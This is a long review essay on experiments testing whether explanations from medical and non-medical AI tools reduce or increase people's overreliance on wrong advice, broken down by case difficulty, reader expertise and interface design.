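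Some clinicians say the details of an explanation don't matter much to them. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses about a tool that warns when a patient is likely to deteriorate. They showed the clinicians correct alerts, each with reasons from two explanation methods. For one patient, one method put the vital sign that had triggered the alarm at the top of its list, and the other left it out. Such conflicts did not greatly concern the clinicians as long as the alert was accurate. That is reasonable if they know the alert is accurate, but at the bedside they would have to decide before finding out. A clinician who ignores conflicting reasons also loses one way to notice that an explanation may be unreliable.

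More encouragingly, *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* reports that when people read chest X-rays with AI, explanations they could verify against the film helped them check the evidence. Readers may therefore use an explanation more when it points them to something they can see for themselves.

### Why high ratings for clarity are weak evidence

Researchers often measure understanding by asking clinicians how clear or useful an explanation was. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists the questions that studies have used. One item under "understanding" asks clinicians whether the system provided useful information for understanding a patient's performance, and a clinician who had misread every chart could still sincerely agree.

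Clinicians can rate an explanation more highly because they misread it. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten cardiologists and internal medicine doctors gave counterfactual statements an average of 4.2 out of 5. One statement was that reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%, and a doctor praised such statements as "actionable guidance for patient counseling". But the 15% refers to the model's output, and lowering a patient's cholesterol might not reduce their real risk by nearly as much. A doctor who understood this might have given the statement a lower score.

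The doctors gave their highest rating, 4.5, to SHAP charts showing which features matter most to the model across all patients. They liked how quickly they could see this. However, a feature that matters most on average may have little influence on the prediction for a particular patient.

People also tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. They often notice this only when they have to explain the thing in detail, which a rating scale never requires. Spillner and colleagues therefore cite a warning against judging explanations by self-reported trust and satisfaction. They also cite earlier experiments in which people's opinions of an AI system did not predict how well they made decisions with it.

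Ratings also do not show which explanations clinicians pay attention to. In the simulated ward, the doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but the ratings did not correlate with how much the doctors had looked at the explanations for any of the four kinds.

The review by Ud Din and colleagues suggests how much relying on ratings could distort the evidence. Of the 51 imaging studies, 21 only surveyed clinicians' perceptions or had one to three specialists check the explanations by eye. Most studies that measured understanding reported a benefit, but only six explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases where the AI was wrong. Two of those six found that explanations helped, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Six studies are too few to estimate reliably how often explanations help or harm, but these results don't support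 assuming that clear explanations are safe.

Researchers could test understanding more directly by asking clinicians to use the explanation. For example, they could show doctors the SHAP chart for the patient with a fever and low oxygen and ask what the model would predict if the fever went away. A doctor who subtracts the fever's 20 points and answers 50% has misread the chart, even if they found it clear. The model would predict 30%, but the chart doesn't contain enough information to work that out, so the right response is that they can't tell.

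## Why can explanations fail on easy cases?

Even a clinician who reads an explanation correctly may gain nothing from it. If the chest X-ray tool outputs "pneumonia" for a patient whose lungs are plainly clear, most radiologists will reject the answer at a glance, with or without the heatmap. This suggests that explanations should help most on hard cases, where people are more likely to accept wrong advice.

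Two non-clinical experiments tested this idea, and their results seem to conflict. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), people solved mazes with an AI's help, and explanations reduced overreliance on hard mazes but not on easy ones. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024), people guessed professions from short biographies, and explanations reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones, where they may have increased it.

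### When is it worth checking the AI's answer?

Checking whether an AI's answer is right takes time and mental effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh this time and effort, mostly without noticing, against what they stand to gain from being right. When checking seems like too much trouble, they accept the AI's answer. An explanation therefore reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile.

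One proposed reason many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations is that checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. In one experiment, people answered questions about a passage, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In another, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal. The explanation listed the calories in each ingredient, and checking that list was about as much work as estimating the total.

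For example, suppose a radiologist is willing to spend up to five minutes (300 seconds) to avoid one wrong report, and the tool is wrong on 20% of films. If a check always reveals a mistake, each check is worth up to 0.2 × 300 = 60 seconds.

In the easy case, the tool outputs "pneumonia" for a film with clear lungs. Checking the film takes the radiologist ten seconds without a heatmap and five with one. Both times are well under 60 seconds, so the radiologist checks and rejects the answer either way, and the heatmap saves five seconds without preventing any mistakes.

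In the hard case, the tool outputs "rib fracture" for a patient with no broken ribs. Tracing all 24 ribs would take two minutes, which is more than the check is worth, so the radiologist accepts the answer. If the tool marks the suspicious rib, the check takes only 20 seconds, so the radiologist looks, sees that the "fracture" is the edge of the shoulder blade, and rejects the answer. A written description of the location that took 90 seconds to follow would not have prevented the mistake.

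Nobody does this sum while reading a film, but researchers can test the model's predictions. If the radiologist were willing to spend 15 minutes to avoid the mistake, a check would be worth 180 seconds, and they would trace all the ribs without any help. If the tool were wrong on only 5% of films, a check would be worth 15 seconds, and they would not even look at the marked rib.

### The maze experiments

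Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 people, recruited online, solved mazes with an AI's help. Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI suggested one. Easy mazes measured 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. The AI was normally right 80% of the time. The main kind of explanation highlighted the AI's path from the start to its chosen exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

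In the first study, half of the 340 participants saw the highlighted path and half saw only the suggested exit. The table shows how much more people overrelied without the path than with it, apparently in log-odds, where 0 means no difference.

| Maze | Extra overreliance without the path | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |

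On that scale, 1.74 means the odds of accepting a wrong answer on a hard maze were about 5.7 times as high without the path as with it. For example, if people with the path accepted 20% of wrong answers, people without it would accept about 59%.

The interval for the easy-maze result includes 1.74, so the path could have had just as strong an effect on easy mazes. But there was very little overreliance to reduce. The researchers had kept only easy mazes that all their test solvers got right, and people without explanations had roughly 50 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer on a medium maze as on an easy one.

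The later studies also supported the cost-benefit model. In the second study, the researchers gave the path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". People accepted more wrong answers with this list than with the highlighted path, and about as many as with no explanation. The list contained the same information, but it was hard to follow through a large maze.

In the fourth study, 114 people earned a bonus of either one cent or 50 cents for each hard maze they got right. They overrelied less when the bonus was larger, and the highlighted path again reduced overreliance. In the fifth, 76 people made choices that showed how much money an explanation was worth to them. They valued explanations more when the mazes were harder and when the explanations were easier to follow.

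The strongest result came from the third study, in which the path turned blue after an illegal wall crossing. The 15 people who saw this version on hard mazes accepted none of the wrong answers. That is a small sample, and a medical tool could rarely mark its errors this way, because software that could reliably identify its own mistakes could usually correct them.

Even the ordinary highlighted path was a much better explanation than most clinicians get from AI. It was a complete argument for the AI's answer, with a visible flaw whenever the answer was wrong. By contrast, a heatmap supporting a diagnosis of pneumonia may look just as reasonable when the patient actually has heart failure.

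### The biography experiment

Zhang and colleagues wanted to study decision difficulty, which is how hard it is to choose between several plausible answers. In their example, one medical image may be no more complex than another, but its diagnosis may be much less clear. A harder maze takes more work but doesn't pose this kind of difficulty, because it still has one right exit that anyone can find with enough patience.

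The study's 200 participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. When participants had help from an AI, its answer appeared above the biography. For 97 of them, LIME also highlighted the words that most influenced the answer. The researchers chose 14 biographies that the AI got wrong. Each participant judged nine of these without AI and the other five with it, mixed in with 14 that the AI got right.

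To score the difficulty of each biography, the researchers used the answers that people gave without AI:

d = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

Here a is the share of people who chose the most common answer. The difficulty ranges from 0, when everyone agrees (a = 1), to 1, when people split evenly among the five professions (a = 0.2). Agreement of 80% gives a difficulty of 0.25, and 40% gives 0.75. The score doesn't depend on which answer is right, so a biography would count as easy if nearly everyone chose the same wrong answer.

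The easiest of the 14 biographies scored 0.055, meaning about 96% of people agreed. It described a woman who began her teaching career at an elementary school, and the AI's answer was "professor". The hardest scored 0.611, meaning about 51% agreed. It described the founder of a centre that helps children with learning difficulties. The AI's answer was "psychologist", but the right answer was "teacher".

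The table converts the paper's statistical estimates into the percentage of people who chose the AI's wrong answer.

| Decision difficulty | No AI | AI's answer alone | AI's answer with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (below 0.25) | 4% | 21% | 13% |
| Medium (0.25 to 0.5) | 26% | 48% | 43% |
| Hard (above 0.5) | 51% | 74% | 77% |

Explanations lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about eight percentage points on easy biographies and raised it by about three on hard ones. In a model of all the biographies, the effect of explanations changed significantly with difficulty (p = 0.039). At a difficulty of 0, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were about three times as high without an explanation as with one. The benefit of explanations shrank as difficulty rose and disappeared at a difficulty of about 0.5, where 60% of people agree.

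The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Explanations made no statistically significant difference in any of the three difficulty groups, and the three-point rise on hard biographies could easily be due to chance (p = 0.585). When the researchers analysed how often people chose the right profession, the effect of explanations no longer changed significantly with difficulty. On hard biographies, people chose the right profession slightly more often with explanations (about 20% of the time) than without (18%).

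Much of the apparent overreliance on the AI for hard biographies was also not caused by the AI, since 51% of people chose the same wrong answer without seeing the AI's. Some of those answers were reasonable. One biography described a woman who had been a professor of public policy at Harvard for ten years, but the data set labelled her a psychologist, so "professor" counted as wrong.

Zhang and colleagues explain their results by arguing that people can check an AI's reasons only if they already have some idea of the right answer. Someone who already thinks a biography describes a schoolteacher can see that the highlighted words are poor evidence for "professor", but someone who can't decide between the two has nothing to check them against and may take them as a reason to agree with the AI.

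### Can both results be right?

"Hard" meant different things in the two experiments. A hard maze takes a long time to solve, but a person can check whether the highlighted path crosses a wall by following it. Rereading a hard biography doesn't settle the question, though the biography may take no longer to read than an easy one.

The cost-benefit model can cover both situations if it includes the chance that a check would reveal a mistake. The value of a check is then the AI's error rate, times that chance, times the effort the reader would spend to avoid a mistake. The chance was 100% for the clear lungs and the unbroken ribs. But if a film has hazy shadows that could mean pneumonia or heart failure, a radiologist who studies the heatmap might have only a 5% chance of spotting a wrong answer. The check is then worth 0.2 × 0.05 × 300 = 3 seconds, so even a 20-second look isn't worthwhile.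 A conscientious radiologist who looked anyway would still miss 19 out of 20 mistakes. They might also misread the heatmap, but reading it correctly would not make the film less ambiguous.

Explanations seemed to help on easy biographies but not on easy mazes. Even an easy biography takes some work, because the reader has to get through a paragraph of text. Participants earned only a penny for each right answer, and some evidently didn't read carefully. They accepted 21% of the AI's wrong answers on easy biographies, though they rarely made the same mistakes when working alone. The highlighted words may have helped them notice the AI's mistakes faster. An easy biography is more like a large maze than a small one, because checking takes enough effort that people skip it, but those who do check can recognise a wrong answer.

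This account fits both sets of results, but neither experiment tested it. The explanations also differed: a path through a maze shows whether the answer is right, while LIME only shows which words influenced the AI. Unlike the biography readers, the maze solvers had also practised with the AI and learned after each practice maze whether they were right. To separate these causes, researchers would need to vary both the work and the ambiguity within one task, using the same kind of explanation throughout.

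Another non-clinical experiment, with the same lead author as the biography study, used brain activity to measure difficulty. In *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024) analysed data from 34 people who wore EEG caps, which record the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Participants had six seconds to identify the object in a noisy photograph from four options. They then saw the AI's answer and chose again. In one of two sessions, the answer came with a Grad-CAM heatmap.

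As a task becomes more demanding, theta waves at the front of the head tend to strengthen and alpha waves further back to weaken. The researchers used the ratio of the two to sort each person's decisions into high and low mental workload. This accounted for how the same picture can be easy for one person and hard for another.

Explanations had no significant effect on accuracy at either level of workload. The odds ratio was 0.95 for low-workload decisions (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.24) and 1.14 for high-workload ones (0.97 to 1.36), where 1 means no effect. Explanations also had no significant effect on overreliance, though with 34 people the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

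Workload itself made a large difference. On low-workload pictures, people with the AI's help were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. On high-workload pictures, they were less accurate than the AI alone, and their odds of correctly resisting wrong advice were about a tenth of those on low-workload pictures. Part of that drop comes from the scoring. When someone's first answer was wrong, switching to a different wrong answer from the AI counted as overreliance, but keeping their own wrong answer didn't count at all. People start with more wrong answers on high-workload pictures, so the score would fall somewhat even if they treated advice the same way.

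These heatmaps were a poor way to check the AI. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the highlighted area often makes sense even when the answer is wrong. The heatmaps' failure at both levels therefore doesn't favour either the maze result or the biography result.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) supports the view that explanations do little for people who are struggling. Participants got 37.0% of answers right on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. The explanations didn't improve accuracy, but they made participants significantly more confident. Participants had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would have done much better by accepting all its answers. Those who were less sure of their first answer were more likely to switch to the AI's, which is consistent with ambiguity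 making people rely on AI more. However, these averages combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so they don't show whether explanations changed overreliance.

### Clinical results by case difficulty

Evidence from medicine is limited. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers often ignore task difficulty when they measure appropriate reliance, and few studies of clinicians report the effect of explanations separately for easy and hard cases.

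In a small study of rare genetic conditions, *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (Sümer, Huber and colleagues, 2025), 31 medical geneticists looked at 18 photographs of faces and decided whether each person had one of five syndromes or none of them. Two clinicians had sorted the photographs into nine with obvious signs of the condition and nine with subtle ones. The geneticists answered once alone and again after seeing an AI's predicted probabilities. The AI also showed 13 of them a heatmap and scores for the eyes, nose and mouth. The table shows the change in accuracy after the AI's help, in percentage points.

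| Photographs | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | +13.6 | +14.4 |
| Hard | −2.3 | −8.3 |

On easy photographs, the AI's prediction helped and the explanation added almost nothing. On hard ones, the geneticists did worse after seeing the AI's output, and their scores fell six points more with explanations. This resembles the biography experiment, but six points is only about seven answers among the 13 geneticists who saw explanations. Sümer and colleagues did not test the difference, and it could easily be due to chance. The AI was also wrong on six of the 18 photographs. If most of those were hard ones, the lower scores may be due more to wrong advice than to the difficulty of the photographs.

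Two photographs show how an explanation's usefulness can depend on what the reader already knows. In one, the AI correctly identified Noonan syndrome, and the heatmap highlighted the downward slant of the eyes, a classic sign of the condition. Geneticists who saw the heatmap improved more than those who saw only the prediction.

In the other case, the patient had Kabuki syndrome, but the AI gave an 89.5% probability to a different condition. The heatmap highlighted the eyebrows, which can have a characteristic look in Kabuki syndrome. This could have alerted a reader to the mistake, but an expert on the research team thought many clinicians would not know the sign. The geneticists who saw the heatmap were less confident in the AI's wrong answer than those who didn't see it, but their accuracy fell further.

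The closest clinical evidence that explanations can make doctors misread easy cases they would otherwise read correctly comes from screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, asked ten ophthalmologists to grade 1,796 retinal images. The doctors worked without help, with a chart of the AI's predicted grades, or with the chart and a heatmap. The chart and heatmap made them more accurate for patients who had the disease (p < 0.001) but less accurate for patients who didn't (p = 0.006).

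A heatmap on a healthy retina may draw the doctor's attention to a harmless spot they would otherwise have ignored. But the absence of disease is only a rough measure of how easy a case is, since some healthy eyes are hard to judge. If doctors using heatmaps were compared with doctors reading unaided, the AI's predicted grades may also have caused part of the drop in accuracy.

Small losses of accuracy on healthy patients matter in screening because so many of the patients are healthy. When doctors looked for at least moderate disease, adding the heatmap to the grades raised the share of cases they detected from 87.5% to 88.7%, but lowered the share of patients without such disease whom they correctly cleared from 96.1% to 95.5%. If 100 of 1,000 patients had such disease, doctors with heatmaps would find about one more case and raise about five more false alarms. Both differences are small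 enough that they could be due to chance. Even if they are real, one more detected case may be worth five false alarms, because untreated retinopathy can cause blindness.

In an earlier summary of the study, *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading*, Taly, Joseph and colleagues (2019) report that nine ophthalmologists graded diseased eyes correctly 47.5% of the time alone, 56.9% with the model's predicted grades and 61.5% with a heatmap as well. For most cases, the heatmap gave no benefit beyond the predicted grades. It helped when the image was poor, when the patient had some disease and the model was uncertain, and when the disease was advanced but had signs that doctors often missed, such as scars from earlier laser treatment.

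The scars fit the account drawn from the mazes, and so do the bleeds in the CT experiment by Gaube and colleagues, because a doctor can easily overlook either but recognise it once it is marked. The benefit when the model was uncertain fits less well, because those eyes were presumably among the more ambiguous ones, where the biography experiment suggests there would be little help. But doctors know far more about retinas than the public knows about strangers' careers, so an image may be clear to an ophthalmologist who knows where to look even when the model is uncertain.

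A later retinopathy tool, described in *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence*, shows heatmaps only when it detects disease, partly because heatmaps slow doctors down.

### Where clinicians want explanations

Clinicians also see less need for explanations of routine decisions. Rahman and colleagues interviewed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses about AI alerts, who often considered explanations unnecessary for allocating beds, ordering routine blood tests or giving pain relief. Six said the need depended on how complex the patient's condition or the decision was. One paediatric nurse saw less need for a complex explanation for moving a patient to a particular bed than for diagnosing a pneumonia that could be mistaken for chronic lung disease.

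The clinicians gave opinions about usefulness, and the interviews didn't measure whether explanations changed decisions. Their examples also mix difficulty with stakes. Choosing a bed is usually simple and low-risk, but a collapsed lung can be obvious on an X-ray and still kill the patient if a busy doctor accepts an AI's incorrect "normal" result. In the cost-benefit model, high stakes make checking more worthwhile even when the case is easy.

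If the biography result holds for clinicians, a list of what influenced the AI would help least with the ambiguous diagnoses for which they most want an explanation. But the clinicians wanted more than such a list. Nine of the 14 wanted the tool to consider context such as the patient's history and other illnesses, and ten wanted information they could act on, such as trends in breathing rate or blood pressure. This information could help a doctor torn between pneumonia and chronic lung disease form their own view of the patient, which they could then compare with the AI's answer.

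## Does the reader's expertise change the effect?

The biography experiment suggested that people can check an AI's reasons only when they already have some idea of the right answer. If so, experts should be better at it than novices. Suppose the chest X-ray tool outputs "pneumonia" for a patient with heart failure and cites a cloudy area at the base of the right lung. A radiologist looks at the film, notices the enlarged heart and rejects the answer. A junior doctor finds the cloudy area but doesn't think to check the heart. The patient, reading the same explanation, can't check any of it.

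When an AI tool correctly flags pneumonia, a radiologist has probably already seen it, while a junior doctor may have missed it. So explanations could help novices more than experts when the advice is right and harm them more when it is wrong. But experts may still dismiss correct advice because they trust their own judgement, or accept wrong advice because the reasoning resembles their own.

### Skin disease: the public and primary care physicians

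Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, fully describe the skin-disease research that appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. In their first experiment, 623 people with no medical background judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten of the 12. Some people saw only its prediction and confidence level. Others also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023.

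People were right 69.7% of the time alone and 75.8% with the AI. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy with each version.

| What people saw | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations came out best overall because the AI was right five times out of six. Compared with the prediction alone, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a less accurate AI, written explanations would do more harm than good when the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

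The differences between the versions are less certain than the effect of the AI itself. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between versions, and each person saw only two wrong predictions. When the AI was wrong, the extra harm from written explanations was only just significant. Xu and colleagues estimated it at 4.8 points after adjusting for age and other factors (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3).

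The quality of the writing seemed to matter little to these readers. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, people were 11.7 points more accurate with text than with a heatmap. The doctors and students in the chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues showed a smaller difference in the same direction. Wrong predictions also came with text that was partly true. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, and the text correctly described the mole as lopsided. Anyone could see that in the photograph, but it takes training to know that some harmless moles are lopsided too.

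It still made sense for most of these people to defer to the AI. Someone who accepted every prediction would have been right 83.3% of the time, well above the average person's score with or without help. Lack and colleagues describe a philosophical test that the AI passes here, under which it is reasonable to treat someone as an authority if they are more likely than you to reach the right answer. But fluent text would make a less accurate AI sound just as authoritative, and a member of the public has little way to tell the two apart.

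In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the much harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses, in order, for photographs of skin conditions. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI was right on about 79% of the cases, and its help raised the physicians' accuracy by 21.5 points. The prediction alone helped most (25.8 points) and the written explanation least (17.7 points), though the difference between them was not significant. Among the public, the order was reversed. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same figures for the published version.

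When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist wrong advice. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu suggests that this is because a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, whereas a non-expert uses the explanation to form an opinion.

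That may be true, but this experiment is weak evidence for it, because the physicians' accuracy was already too low to fall much. If they were right on 11.5% of the cases the AI got wrong before seeing its answer, their accuracy could not have fallen by 21 points, as the public's did. The score also would not have changed if a physician replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis.

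Whatever protected the physicians from the AI's wrong advice also led them to discount much of its correct advice. Even with its help, their first diagnosis was right only about 33% of the time, and they would have done far better by copying its answers. Their three diagnoses included the right one about 60% of the time, which suggests that many physicians added the AI's answer to their list but kept their own at the top.

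To compare people with different training on the same task, the researchers also recruited 320 medical students. They classed participants as "deferential" if those participants got cases right only when the AI did. The share of deferential participants was about seven percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). But the label partly reflects knowledge, because the task was so hard that a physician who ignored the AI completely would still have a 78% chance of missing two cases that the AI got wrong, and could count as deferential. According to Columbia University's account of the study, the effect of the AI's fluency "fades sharply, though not completely, with clinical training", but the comparison with students supports only some fading, not a sharp decline.

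Xu says physicians deferred more when a written explanation came first, based on a 19-percentage-point rise in the share of deferential physicians. That fits Xu's account, since a physician who hasn't yet formed a view has nothing to check the explanation against. But with eight combinations of explanation and order, each group had only about 19 physicians, so the rise amounts to about four people.

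### Chest X-rays: radiologists and other doctors

Two earlier experiments compared doctors with different levels of expertise on a task that the experts could do well. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight patients from chest X-rays and short case descriptions. Every case came with advice, which was right for six patients and wrong for two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

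The stated source of the advice did not significantly affect accuracy. Radiologists rated advice labeled as coming from an AI as lower in quality, but they were no better at rejecting it in the two cases where it was wrong.

| Diagnoses on the two cases with wrong advice | Radiologists | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 28% | 17% |
| One right | 44% | 41% |
| Both wrong | 28% | 42% |

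Radiologists were right about 50% of the time when the advice was wrong, compared with about 38% for the other doctors. But radiologists were also more accurate when the advice was right, and the gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice was about as large for them (40 percentage points) as for the others (38). Expertise made the doctors better at reading X-rays but didn't clearly make them less sensitive to bad advice.

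Everyone in this experiment received advice, so some of their mistakes may have had other causes. The researchers deliberately included films with abnormalities in places where doctors often miss them, such as behind the heart. The experiment also didn't vary whether the advice came with an explanation.

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) tested 106 radiologists and 117 other doctors on the same patients. All the AI advice was correct, and in half the cases arrows on the X-ray pointed to the abnormality. The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 points among the non-radiologists (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among the radiologists, which was not significant (p = 0.120).

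The results don't establish that only non-radiologists benefit, although the title suggests it. The two gains differ by only 2.3 points, and the researchers did not test that difference. Radiologists also had little room to improve, since they were correct about 95% of the time when they saw arrows and believed the advice came from an AI. On the hardest case, where they did worse, the arrows seemed to help them substantially too.

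Because the advice was always right, doctors were correct whenever they agreed with it. The arrows may have helped them see the abnormality, or just persuaded them to agree. If a real tool were right on 80 films in 100, the arrows would give non-radiologists about 4.5 more correct diagnoses on those 80. To cancel that out, wrongly placed arrows would have to lower accuracy by about 23 percentage points on the other 20, more than three times the extra harm that written explanations did to the public in the skin experiment. So arrows would probably help these doctors on average, if a tool could place them as well as the human expert who drew them for this study.

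### Who gains more from AI advice?

The skin and chest X-ray results fit a wider but inconsistent pattern. In their review of AI decision support, Jackson and colleagues found nine studies in which AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts about equally, six in which non-experts gained more, and two in which experts gained more. Most of these results concern AI advice in general rather than explanations.

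The review found somewhat clearer differences in behaviour. In four of five studies, experts trusted AI less than non-experts did or thought it less helpful. In five of ten studies, experts agreed with AI less often, while the other five found no clear relationship. Two studies found experts less likely to follow wrong advice, but one was the 2021 chest X-ray experiment, so the review adds only one more study on this point.

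Jackson and colleagues suggest that expertise mainly affects how much advice people accept, and that whether accepting it helps depends on how accurate they are compared with the AI. Suppose a tool is right on 80% of films. A trainee who is right on 65% alone would gain 15 points by accepting every answer, while a specialist who is right on 90% would lose 10. If the specialist accepts less advice than the trainee, both may be acting sensibly, even if neither can tell which answers are wrong. This could explain why studies disagree about who gains more, since the result would depend on how accurate the AI was compared with the people tested.

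There is little evidence that expertise changes the effect of explanations in particular. In one study in the review, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI was uncertain, as one would expect from the biography experiment.

### When experience goes with worse decisions

Other results suggest that experience can make explanations more dangerous. In a 2024 neurology experiment that Jackson and colleagues include in their review, 81 members of two neurological societies and 284 members of the public answered questions with an AI's recommendations. The researchers randomly assigned each person either no explanation or one of seven kinds, such as a decision tree or similar past cases. The kind of explanation did not predict how well people did. But more experienced neurologists who found the AI easy to understand tended to do worse (p = 0.021).

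The finding is a correlation, because the researchers could assign explanations but could not control how clear each neurologist found them. Neurologists who struggled with the questions may have relied on the explanations more and so judged them more favorably. The finding also conflicts with the ultrasound experiment by Nicolson and colleagues, in which the readers who found explanations helpful were usually the ones who improved, and experience did not predict who would benefit.

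Experience could still plausibly do harm, because a doctor who recognises the form of an argument may check its content less carefully. The neurologists found decision trees clearer than the public did, perhaps because doctors use similar charts in their own work. In Bergomi and colleagues' study at the hospital in Pavia, an emergency doctor liked the tree-shaped explanations because they resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use.

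The same hospital study found that clinicians with more years of experience agreed with the AI more often, although half of its predictions were wrong. The trend was strong among infectious disease specialists and much weaker among emergency doctors. More experienced clinicians also finished the survey faster. The three who said they were familiar with AI agreed with the fewest predictions (70% to 80%), but the two sceptics both agreed with 90%.

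These figures are weak evidence because, with ten patients per clinician, the whole range from 70% to 100% agreement is a difference of three patients. All ten clinicians were also specialists, so the study compared experienced doctors with very experienced ones and can't show how either group would compare with trainees.

### Can one explanation serve specialists, trainees and patients?

The reader's expertise probably doesn't change the effect, although specialists, trainees and patients need different things from an explanation. A radiologist mostly needs to know where to look and can judge the rest. A trainee may also need to know why a cloudy area suggests pneumonia and what else could cause it.

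Patients are the hardest group to design explanations for, because an explanation they can't check mainly persuades them. Xu and colleagues suggest showing the public similar images instead of fluent text, since images encourage people to compare. Their results support this only modestly. Wrong predictions reduced accuracy less among people who saw similar images than among people who read text, but more than among people who saw no explanation.

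Written explanations raised the correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy from 0.08 without AI to 0.49. Among the public, they made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong. A hospital might therefore have good reason to show written explanations to its doctors but not to its patients.

Job titles are a crude way to decide who sees what, however. The primary care physicians were qualified doctors, but without help they nearly always misdiagnosed these skin photographs. Specialists also differ from one another. In the 2021 chest X-ray experiment, 28% of the radiologists misdiagnosed both cases that came with wrong advice, while 17% of the other doctors got both right. Gaube and colleagues looked for characteristics that would predict who was susceptible to wrong advice, and found none in either group.

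## Which designs reduce overreliance?

A design can reduce overreliance just by making people accept fewer of the AI's answers, right or wrong. Suppose the chest X-ray tool is right on 80 of 100 films, and radiologists accept 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The hospital then starts warning them on every film that the tool makes mistakes. This makes them more sceptical, and they now accept 60% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. They accept eight wrong answers instead of 12, but only 48 right ones instead of 64, so their correct decisions (right answers accepted plus wrong answers rejected) fall from 72 to 60.

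A better design would lead clinicians to reject more of the AI's wrong answers while still accepting the right ones. To show this, researchers need to compare the design with the AI's ordinary output and report results separately for right and wrong advice. The experiments below that come closest to this test are non-clinical. The clinical ones mostly measured opinions, or never showed clinicians an AI answer that could be wrong.

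Adding detail to heatmaps doesn't seem to reduce overreliance. Ud Din and colleagues describe a 2023 mammography experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Heatmaps did not reduce overreliance on wrong suggestions, with or without numerical information.

Changing the layout of an explanation may not help either. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 22 general practitioners to diagnose lung conditions in 40 simulated patients. The doctors read each case for up to 90 seconds, saw an AI's diagnosis and explanation, and chose one of three answers. The explanation was a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. Decision trees took the least mental effort and doctors trusted highlighted text most, but the layout had no significant effect on accuracy. The doctors were right 97.5%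 of the time with a more reliable AI and 95.5% with a less reliable one, which left little room for the layout to make a difference.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing means designing the interface so that people have to think before they can accept advice. In one version, the radiologist sees only the film and records a diagnosis of heart failure. The tool then displays "pneumonia" with its heatmap, and the radiologist can keep the first diagnosis or change it.

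Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three cognitive forcing designs in a non-clinical experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (2021). One asked people for their own answer first, one made them wait for the AI's suggestion, and one showed the suggestion only on request. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and its explanation straight away. But people also relied somewhat less on correct suggestions, and they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

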